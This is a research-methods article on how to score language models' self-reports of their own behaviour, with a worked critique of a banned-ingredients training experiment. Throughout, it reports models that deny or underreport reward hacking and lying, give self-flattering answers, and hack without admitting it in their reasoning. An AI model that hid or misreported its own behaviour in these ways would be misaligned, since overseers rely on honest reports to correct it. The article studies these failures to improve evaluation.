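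Wording made a difference in isolated cases. Llama 4 Maverick answered 0% for every condition in PropensityBench until the researchers asked in slang and added that models do this all the time. It then gave a nonzero rate for 9 of 23 conditions, and its answers correlated at about 0.47 with its behaviour. The other models they tried responded to the same prompt with flat denials or noise. Researchers who try many wordings and report the best one will therefore overstate accuracy, unless they choose the wording on one set of conditions and score it on another, as Blandfort and Pawar did for their main results.

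### Asking about "you"

On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the models' reports about themselves were 15 points lower on average than their answers about AI agents in general (95% interval from 11 to 19). The gap was 9 points when the models could see the exact test items. On the test of factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, their reports about themselves were higher than their answers about agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar call this pattern a self-flattering shift. They added the analysis after seeing the final results, so it is exploratory, but the interval is well away from zero.

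A flattering shift doesn't always make a report less accurate. The table gives the average prediction minus the average measured rate, in percentage points, for four of the tests:

| Test | Report about itself | Answer about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −2 | +31 |
| PropensityBench | −42 | −35 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | −34 | −19 |
| Factual knowledge | −8 | −15 |

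On the reward-hacking test, the models greatly overestimated how often AI agents in general would hack, so the lower figures they gave for themselves were closer to the truth on average. On PropensityBench, they underestimated the rates for both themselves and AI agents in general, and asking about "you" rather than "AI agents" accounts for only a small part of the error. The remedy is to ask both questions and compare each answer with the measured rate. The answer about "AI agents" should not be treated as a corrected self-report, because the answers to the two questions also rank the situations differently.

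Describing the behaviour more fully can increase denial. On the reward-hacking test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average self-reported rate fell from 75% to 0% when the question explained that the behaviour meant picking the wrong answer for points, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's fell from 44% to 8%. On factual knowledge, where no answer admits wrongdoing, the same kind of explanation helped slightly. Researchers who add detail to make a question fairer should therefore check that it doesn't also make the question more incriminating.

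### Allowing a neutral answer

A model may have no stable preference, but a question with two options makes it pick one. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much this matters for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. They asked each model which of two values it puts first, and produced a stated ranking from how often each value won. They then derived a second ranking from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas that set the values against each other, and correlated the two rankings.

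When Llama-3.1-405B had to choose between two options in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation between the two resulting rankings was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, although the choices in the dilemmas were the same. Mahajan and colleagues excluded the neutral answers from the ranking, so only comparisons where the model picked an option counted. When they allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models, because few decisive choices remained to rank.

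The choice of answer options also affects conclusions about capability. When neutral answers were allowed only in the abstract questions, more capable models showed closer agreement between the two rankings (a rank correlation of 0.58 across 16 models). The relationship was not significant when all questions had two options.

The 0.7 correlation covers only the preferences that models stated, and they gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of the abstract questions. Researchers should publish the share of neutral answers next to the correlation. A high share can also lead researchers to exclude a model altogether. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) compared stated and revealed preferences in three models, but excluded Claude from the comparison because it mostly answered neutrally, so the result covers only models that state a preference.

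The prompt for the behavioural test needs as much care as the question. Mahajan and colleagues gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before the dilemmas, and agreement often got worse. If a model can see its self-report during the test, researchers are no longer measuring how it would have acted without the report. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) point out that earlier work usually told models to act in specific ways, so the results could reflect obedience instead of preference. They tested whether preferences affect behaviour without such instructions. Blandfort and Pawar list the study among those in which stated preferences predict behaviour in particular settings, which is compatible with their own weak results for reports across many situations.

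### Showing the model an output

Researchers can show a model an example of a habit and ask the model to assess it, instead of asking about the habit in the abstract. *Shallow Beliefs* did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws in their training environments. They then showed the model, as it was before RL, reward-hacking answers that models had produced during RL.

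In one version, the researchers inserted the answer as the model's own previous turn and asked questions such as whether its creators would be proud of it. In the other, they told the model that another AI had written the answer. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 (condemns reward hacking) to 100 (endorses it). The model trained on the documents was more approving than the original model in both versions.

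This is good evidence that the documents changed the model's stated opinion, but it can't show whether the model judges itself more kindly than others, because only three of the six questions were nearly the same in both versions. Among the other three, one question about the other AI included an explicit statement that the answer exploited a vulnerability. A fair test of self-favouring would use identical answers and questions and change only the named writer.

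The main finding of *Shallow Beliefs* is a reason not to use a model's approval of hacking as a measure of anything else. The researchers had hoped that a model which saw hacking as acceptable would not become more broadly misaligned when it learned to hack. After RL taught the models to hack almost every time, those trained on documents presenting hacking as acceptable scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those without the documents. One part of the measure was already high before RL in the model trained on the documents. With that part removed, RL raised that model's score by 0.134 and the original model's by 0.033. Putting a similar message in the prompt during RL did prevent the increase.

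"Reward hacking is fine" expresses an opinion rather than reporting a rate, and in this experiment it poorly predicted how further training would change the model.

### Correlation and error

Suppose a model reports hack rates of 10%, 20% and 30% on three kinds of task, and the measured rates are 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation between reported and measured rates is 1, yet every report is 50 points too low. A model that answers 70% for all three tasks has an average error of under 7 points, but its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the reports, which is zero.

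Splitting the squared error into two parts shows what correlation leaves out:

average squared error = (average report − average rate)² + variance of the errors

In the first example, all the error is in the first term, which does not affect the correlation. That model's reports would be ideal for deciding which tasks to inspect first, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether the model is safe to use.

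Whether self-reports beat the generic-subject control can also depend on the measure. In Blandfort and Pawar's results, direct self-reports had a lower correlation than the control (0.04 against 0.16) but a slightly smaller average absolute error (25 points against 27). Neither method is accurate, and the 2-point gap is small, but someone who reported only the errors could claim that models have special knowledge of themselves. The kind of correlation mattered much less, since switching from raw rates to ranks changed no method's average by more than 0.05.

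Researchers also have to decide how to score models that always give the same answer. Suppose six of ten models give varied reports that correlate at 0.30 with their behaviour, and the other four always answer 0%. Leaving out those four gives an average correlation of 0.30, while counting their correlations as zero, as Blandfort and Pawar do, gives 0.18. Counting them is better when the behaviour varies, because a constant report does not track it. In either case, researchers should report the average error alongside the correlation.

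Squared-error scores have a different weakness, leniency. Zeng and colleagues' score for a report of 92% against a measured 20% was 0.48, but an absolute-error score would be 0.28. With squared error, a report 30 points off gets 0.91, and a model that always answers 50% can't score below 0.75. A raw score of 0.9 may therefore sound much better than it is, unless the skill score accompanies it.

### Refusals and denominators

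If a model answers 45 of 100 questions correctly, answers 15 wrongly and refuses the other 40, its accuracy is 75% on the questions it answered (45/60) or 45% on all the questions (45/100). The first figure measures how reliable the model's answers are, and the second measures how often asking a question produces a correct answer. If the model had been forced to answer the other 40 as well, its accuracy on all the questions could have been anywhere from 45% to 85%.

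The choice of measure matters most when comparing two checkpoints. Suppose that after further training the same model refuses 60 questions, answers 36 correctly and gets 4 wrong. Its accuracy on the questions it answers has risen from 75% to 90%, but its accuracy across all 100 questions has fallen from 45% to 36%. It is therefore safest to publish the numbers of refusals, correct answers and wrong answers. Refusals can also depend on settings that seem unrelated to the question. Claude Sonnet 5 answered one of Blandfort and Pawar's questions about PropensityBench with reasoning on, but refused it with reasoning off.

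Admissions of reward hacking need the same care. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours it. RL then rewarded the model for following the hints. Before RL, the researchers had finetuned one copy on reasoning that openly acknowledged the influence of a hint, which they call verbalization finetuning. They had trained another copy to ignore hints. All three versions followed the hints at least 99% of the time after RL. The figures below are for types of hint that neither kind of finetuning had used:

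| Training before RL | Share of hacks admitted | Share of all answers that are unadmitted hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 88% |
| To ignore hints | 1% | 99% |
| To acknowledge hints | 94% | 6% |

Turpin and colleagues calculate the last column as

unadmitted hacks = (1 − share of hacks admitted) × hack rate

The two columns here add up to nearly 100% because the models hacked nearly every time. When models hack at different rates, the two measures can rank them in opposite orders. A model that hacks in 5 of 100 answers and admits none of them has an admission rate of 0%, but only 5% of its answers are unadmitted hacks. A model that hacks in all 100 and admits 90 has an admission rate of 90%, but 10% of its answers are unadmitted hacks. The admission rate is the right measure of how candid a model is about its hacks, while the share of unadmitted hacks measures how many hacks someone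 reading its reasoning would miss.

Neither measure penalises false admissions. A model that claimed in every answer to have followed a hint would have a perfect admission rate, so Turpin and colleagues also check how often models report an influence that was absent. Each admission concerns a single answer, so the 94% is not a score for self-reports of propensities.

### Errors by the grader

When a report is free text, a person or another model has to judge whether it matches the label. Suppose 40% of a model's reports are right, and the grader accepts all of them but also accepts 20% of the wrong ones because they are vague. Measured accuracy is then 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 52%. If training makes the model vaguer, so that it says "I sometimes take shortcuts" about everything, the grader may accept half of the wrong reports. Measured accuracy would then rise to 70% without any gain in the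 model's knowledge.

Researchers can detect whether a grader gives credit for vague reports by grading each report a second time against the label for a different model with a different habit. If the grader accepts "I sometimes take shortcuts" as a match for both a model that edits tests and one that invents citations, the report doesn't identify either habit. The share of mismatched pairs that the grader accepts is the score that reports can get from vagueness alone.

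A grader may also count a mention as an admission, which accounted for the difference between 43.9% and zero in the loan experiment. Turpin and colleagues had their judge model answer first whether the reasoning mentioned the hint, then whether it clearly presented the hint as an influence on the decision. They established that influence separately by pointing the hint at two different answers and checking that the model followed it both times. Their earlier method, removing the hint to see whether the answer changed, can't detect the hint's influence when the model would have chosen that answer anyway.

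What the grader knows about a report can bias its judgement too. A grader that has been told a model was trained to hack may read "I focus on getting the tests to pass" as a confession, but read the same sentence from the earlier checkpoint as ordinary diligence. To prevent this, researchers should remove checkpoint names, mix the reports from both checkpoints in random order and use the same grader for all reports. For reports about rates, the grader can write down each claimed rate without seeing the measured one, and a program can then compute the error.

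*Shallow Beliefs* partially blinds its judge model, which compares each response with two descriptions, one true and one from the invented documents, in random order. For most question types, the judge is not told which description is true, but for one type the instructions identify the false one. Unclear responses count against the belief instead of being excluded. Two other question types have fixed answers that a program can check, and their results agree in direction with the judge's. The paper rightly calls this a consistency check, not proof that the judge is accurate. As another precaution, Blandfort and Pawar have a second model grade the behaviour of the model that normally does the grading.

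Blinding doesn't correct a grader that is wrong about both checkpoints equally, so people need to check a sample. Two people should each label the same random selection of reports without seeing the grader's verdict, and the selection should include reports that the grader rejected as well as ones it accepted. Simple agreement can be misleading here. If the grader and a person each accept 90% of reports at random, they will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

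kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The sample of reports used to check a grader has to be large enough to estimate its error rates precisely. Five grader errors in 100 checked reports are compatible with a true error rate of anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Researchers should calculate the error rates separately for each checkpoint, since training can change how the model being tested phrases its answers.

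### Ignorance or suppression

A model that hacks but denies it may lack information about the habit, or it may have information that its answer doesn't express. Both cases get the same score but need different remedies. More training in self-prediction might help in the first case, while the second requires changing whatever makes the model deny hacking.

Training can change a model's willingness to report its behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. In Turpin and colleagues' experiment, finetuning on other hints raised the share of influenced answers in which the model acknowledged the hint from 8% to 43%, while only slightly increasing how often hints influenced its answers. RL then raised the share to 94%, although the reward depended only on the final answer. The model without this finetuning hacked just as often after RL but admitted only 11% of its hacks. The finetuning may have taught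 the other model to detect a hint's influence as well as to mention it, so the gap doesn't show that the model without it was hiding what it knew. Safety training that teaches a model to condemn cheating may reduce its reports of hacking even while RL makes hacking more common.

Indirect questions give some evidence about which explanation is right. If a model denies a behaviour when asked for a rate but ranks situations correctly in forced choices, it has some information that its direct answer leaves out. This happened to a modest degree on PropensityBench. But questions about AI agents in general did at least as well there, with a correlation of 0.26, so the models seem to have left out general knowledge of AI rather than self-knowledge. The failure of the list experiment also counts against widespread suppression of self-knowledge. That failure isn't decisive, because a model trained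 to deny a habit might also leave it out of a count, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that their methods can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

It would help to also ask a model trained with RL about a harmless habit that the same training made more common, such as adding blessings to answers. If the model reports the blessings accurately but denies hacking, the denial is less likely to come from a general inability to report what RL changed. Hacking may still be harder to recognise than a blessing, so researchers should ideally match the two habits for frequency and for how easily they can be seen in a single answer. Without such evidence, they should record a false denial but leave its cause open.

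| Choice | Effect on the score | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a rate | Flat denials lower the correlation | Add paired comparisons, and keep the rate question to check the level |
| Asking about "you" | Usually lowers reports of harmful behaviour, which may increase or reduce the error | Ask the same question about AI agents in general and compare both with behaviour |
| Trying many wordings | Raises accuracy if only the best result appears | Choose the wording on separate data |
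| Dropping neutral answers | Can raise or lower the correlation | Publish the share of neutral answers and the result with two options |
| Asking for approval of an output | Measures opinion instead of frequency | Ask how often the model does it |
| Using only correlation | Hides reports that are all too high or too low | Add average error and its direction |
| Using only a squared-error score | Makes large errors look small | Subtract the base-rate predictor's score |
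| Leaving out constant reports | Raises the average correlation | Count them as zero where behaviour varies, and give their average error |
| Leaving out refusals | Usually raises accuracy | Publish correct answers, wrong answers and refusals |
| Counting only the share of hacks admitted | Hides how many unadmitted hacks remain, and rewards false admissions | Add the share of all answers that are unadmitted hacks, and the false-admission rate |
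| Accepting vague matches or mere mentions | Raises accuracy | Grade against mismatched labels, and require a claim of influence |
| Telling the grader which checkpoint it is reading | Pushes verdicts towards what the grader expects | Hide the checkpoint, shuffle the reports and have people check a sample |
| Treating every denial as ignorance | Leaves accuracy unchanged but may misstate the cause | Use indirect questions and a harmless habit from the same training |

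## A worked case: the banned-ingredients experiment scored several ways

*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* uses direct questions and probes to compare an original model with trained copies, and RL with supervised finetuning. It concludes that a model trained to follow a rule still has access to that rule and fails only when asked to list what the rule forbids. The self-reports look anywhere from nearly worthless to quite good, depending on how they are scored. The best scores probably come from a model that does not follow the rule.

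### The training and the results

The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small chat model, and banned five ingredients: garlic, butter, sugar, soy sauce and heavy cream. They finetuned some copies on 900 recipes that left these out. They trained others with GRPO on 300 dishes, sampling eight answers at a time and penalizing any mention of the five. During training, they never told any copy that it had a rule.

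They then tested the models on 100 dishes left out of training, with a benchmark of four tiers. Among other things, it asks the model for recipes, asks what a chef would use, and asks the model to list the ingredients it avoids. The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs:

| Measure | Original model | Supervised finetuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes that omit all five ingredients | 4% | about 90% | about 90% |
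| Banned ingredients named on request, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Knowledge of what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |

A rise from 4% to about 90% on 100 dishes is too large to be due to chance, so the self-report "I leave these five out of my recipes" would be true of both kinds of trained model. The researchers detected ingredients by searching for their names, and nobody checked a sample by hand. This method could count peanut butter as butter or miss ghee, but such errors are unlikely to account for so large a change.

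### Why the words themselves may have disappeared

The GRPO reward depended only on whether the five ingredients were absent, regardless of whose cooking the prompt asked about. Following the rule "leave garlic out of my own recipes" therefore earned the same reward as following "never write the word garlic", much as going for the coin and going right did in CoinRun. No answer scored higher for containing the word, so nothing in the reward preserved its use in answers about chefs. The supervised copies had whole recipes to imitate, which the researchers suggest preserved more of their other cooking knowledge.

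A penalty in GRPO can affect answers it was not meant for. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers to mathematics problems could lower the probability of correct ones, or keep it from rising much. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible lessened this effect. A penalty on "garlic" in the model's own recipes could plausibly affect its answers about chefs in a similar way, but the recipe experiment did not trace the effect token by token.

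The larger loss under GRPO is surprising, because RL usually makes models forget less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. When GRPO and supervised finetuning reached the same performance on the new task, GRPO had preserved more of the model's other abilities. They found that forgetting grew with the KL divergence between the original and trained models, which measures how much training changed the probabilities of the model's answers on the new task.

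The two results are compatible. Shenfeld and colleagues tested forgetting on unrelated benchmarks, such as general knowledge and programming, whereas the recipe researchers tested knowledge of the ingredients that the reward penalized. A model could also stay close to the original model on recipes but answer questions about chefs very differently, because a divergence measured on recipes doesn't cover those questions.

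The model may retain the information that aioli contains garlic but be unable to write the word, so the fall from 93% to 14% may not reflect lost knowledge of how chefs cook. The ignorance-or-suppression problem therefore affects this score as well as the self-report.

The researchers also tried a reward that favoured omitting the ingredients when the model spoke for itself and including them when it spoke about a chef. The two goals conflicted during training, with one reward rising as the other fell, and the model ended up including the ingredients in both cases. This was a small experiment with two training runs, and the researchers don't claim that such a reward can't work. The resulting model can't be used to test self-reports of the ban because it no longer follows it.

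### Scoring the lists

The trained models' self-reports score very poorly when measured by the number of banned ingredients they name. The supervised copies named 3.2% of the banned ingredients, and the GRPO copies named 1.4%.

It is more accurate to treat the original model's 0.48 as the number of matches to expect from a model without the ban. The original model used at least one of the five ingredients in 96% of its recipes, so it had no ban on all five to report, and 0.48 can't measure how well it reported one. It may have named sugar or butter just because many people try to avoid them. The paper instead describes the original model as already able to report its constraints, and training as eroding that ability.

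Training raised the rate at which models omitted all five ingredients by about 86 percentage points, so a model that could report this change should have named many more of them. Both kinds of trained model instead named fewer. But listing the ingredients requires writing the words that training suppressed, so this test can't distinguish a lack of information about the rule from an inability to state it.

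### Scoring the predictions

In a separate test, the researchers asked a model which of five ingredients it would use in each of 100 dishes and compared these 500 predictions with the recipes it wrote. They also trained probes to predict the same outcomes from the model's activations at the end of the prompt.

There are two possible base-rate predictors. One gives the same answer for every ingredient and dish, and scores 65%. The other gives the most common outcome for each ingredient separately, and scores 77.4%. The second is the better baseline, because a predictor can know that most recipes contain garlic without knowing anything about a particular dish. The last two columns use it:

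| Predictor | Correct out of 500 | Accuracy | Margin | Share of available margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common outcome for each ingredient | 387 | 77.4% | 0 points | 0% |
| Best probe | 419 | 83.8% | 6.4 points | 28% |
| Model's own answer | 439 | 87.8% | 10.4 points | 46% |

A perfect score would beat the 77.4% baseline by 22.6 points. The model beat it by 10.4 points, about 46% of the available margin. Against the 65% baseline, the model's margin would be 22.8 points, more than twice as large. All these scores describe the same 439 correct predictions. The 10.4-point margin equals a skill score of 0.104, but this can't be ranked against the best average of 0.147 in the benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, because the tasks and base rates differ.

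The model's own answers were correct on 20 more of the 500 predictions than the best probe, a gap of 4 percentage points. If the predictions are treated as independent, the 95% interval for this gap runs from about −0.3 to 8.3 points. Pairing the two methods' predictions could narrow the interval, while accounting for the five predictions that share each dish could widen it. The probe also had an advantage because it was the best of several that read four different layers. Even so, the evidence that the self-report did better is suggestive at most.

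The probe's margin is also uneven, with gains of 14 points on soy sauce and 16 on sugar accounting for 30 of its 32 extra correct predictions. The researchers point out that a probe could achieve this by recognizing the cuisine. A Scandinavian salmon dish would contain no soy sauce whether or not the model had a ban. The same objection applies to the self-report, because any model that knows the dish could guess well.

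### Which model made the predictions

The 87.8% supports the paper's conclusion only if it comes from a model that follows the ban, and the base rates make that very unlikely. A model that omits all five ingredients from 90% of its recipes must omit garlic from at least 90% of them, but garlic was absent in only 19% of cases in the probe data.

The overall base rate leads to the same conclusion. If a model followed the ban on 90% of dishes, always predicting "omitted" would be right at least 90% of the time for every ingredient. The per-ingredient baseline would then be at least 90%, well above the reported 77.4%, and a self-report with 87.8% accuracy would do worse than that baseline.

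The figures fit the original model, which could omit garlic from 19% of its recipes while omitting all five ingredients from only 4%. They might also fit the model trained with the context-dependent reward, since it went back to including the ingredients. Or the researchers may have probed a trained model with a prompt on which the ban had little effect. In each case, the 87.8% doesn't describe the behaviour of the models that omitted the ingredients from 90% of their recipes.

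If the probe data came from the original model, they can't contain any sign of the ban, and the cuisine explanation becomes much more likely. The paper would then be comparing two different models when it contrasts good predictions with poor lists.

### A self-report or a second recipe

Even with the right checkpoint, "What ingredients would you personally use?" is a doubtful test of self-knowledge. The model can answer by planning the dish, as it would if asked for a recipe. A habit of leaving out garlic would shape both the answer and the recipe, so the two would match even if the model had no knowledge of the habit.

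Binder and colleagues say that asking a model for its exact output is the most trivial kind of self-prediction question, because the model can ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt inside it. They asked about properties of the output instead. A similar question here is whether the recipe would contain more than two of the five ingredients.

A second recipe would be a useful baseline. Suppose that, for any given dish, the model either uses an ingredient 93% of the time or omits it 93% of the time. Two separately sampled recipes would then agree about 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²), which is close to the self-report's accuracy. Even a perfect predictor would be right only 93% of the time, so the available margin would shrink from 22.6 to 15.6 points, and the model's share of it would rise from 46% to 67%.

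The answers could still help someone who wants to know what the model will cook. But they would only be evidence that the model knows its habits if they predicted its recipes better than a second recipe did.

### Testing the paper's conclusion

The paper claims that the trained models fail to list their banned ingredients and that they still have access to the ban. The evidence for the first claim is good for this model and this way of asking. The second claim depends on the 87.8% figure, which probably comes from a model without the ban.

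The researchers also tested whether explicit examples would help by adding 20 questions and answers about the ban to the 900 supervised recipes. Every answer named all five ingredients, but the finetuned model still named only 0.16 of them on average, and the share of its recipes that omitted all five fell from 90% to 78%. Twenty examples were therefore too few in this one training run. The result doesn't show whether the model had hidden knowledge of its ban, and success wouldn't have shown this either, because the model could have memorized the answer. The researchers did not try this on the GRPO models.

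The researchers acknowledge other limits. They studied one small model, five ingredients and one domain, with one prompt template per tier. They ran the original model, the added examples and the probes once each. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they could miss information that appears while the model writes. The researchers call for broader tests before anyone applies the results to safety rules.

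### What a repeat should change

Anyone repeating the experiment should test the original, supervised and GRPO models with every question and every probe, and publish each model's omission rate for each ingredient. They should also include a GRPO run with a reward unrelated to ingredients, since RL on recipes might change the reports by itself.

The questions should not require the model to write a banned word. For example, the researchers could show the model two ingredients labelled A and B, one banned and the other equally common in the original model's recipes, and ask which it uses less often. Blandfort and Pawar got better results from forced choices than from direct questions about rates, although the models in their study had no trained ban. A GRPO model may still avoid the letter that stands for garlic, so the researchers should also ask which ingredient it uses more often. A model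 that merely avoids garlic would choose the other ingredient both times, while one that reports its habit correctly would choose garlic when asked which it uses less often.

They should ask about chefs in the same format, to find out whether the model can still express other facts about the ingredients:

| Answers about chefs | Answers about itself | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | The model can report its habit, and having to write the words probably caused the earlier failure |
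| Accurate | At chance | The model can answer questions about the ingredients but does not report its own habit |
| At chance | At chance | The model may lack the knowledge or be unable to express it, so the result settles little |

Accurate answers could still come from guessing that assistants avoid unhealthy ingredients. To rule this out, the researchers could train ten models, each with five banned ingredients drawn at random from a list of 50, and ask every model about all ten sets of bans. If the models identify their own bans much better than other models do, general knowledge of cooking or AI can't explain the result.

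The repeat could check reports of rates by asking the model how likely each ingredient is to appear in a recipe, as Zeng and colleagues did for built-in functions in code. Rewording their question barely changed the average raw score, which stayed between 0.767 and 0.770 across four versions. But their models had not been trained to avoid the words in the questions, so the repeat should also test several wordings.

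The researchers suggest moving the experiment to programming and banning an outdated library function. The task would then determine whether the function was relevant, and a program could detect its use by parsing the code. This would remove most of the uncertainty about cuisine. They also suggest putting the question about the model and the question about a chef in the same training example, to help the model learn a ban that covers only its own recipes. If that worked, the model could still write "garlic" when discussing other cooks, and asking it to list its banned ingredients would be a much fairer test.
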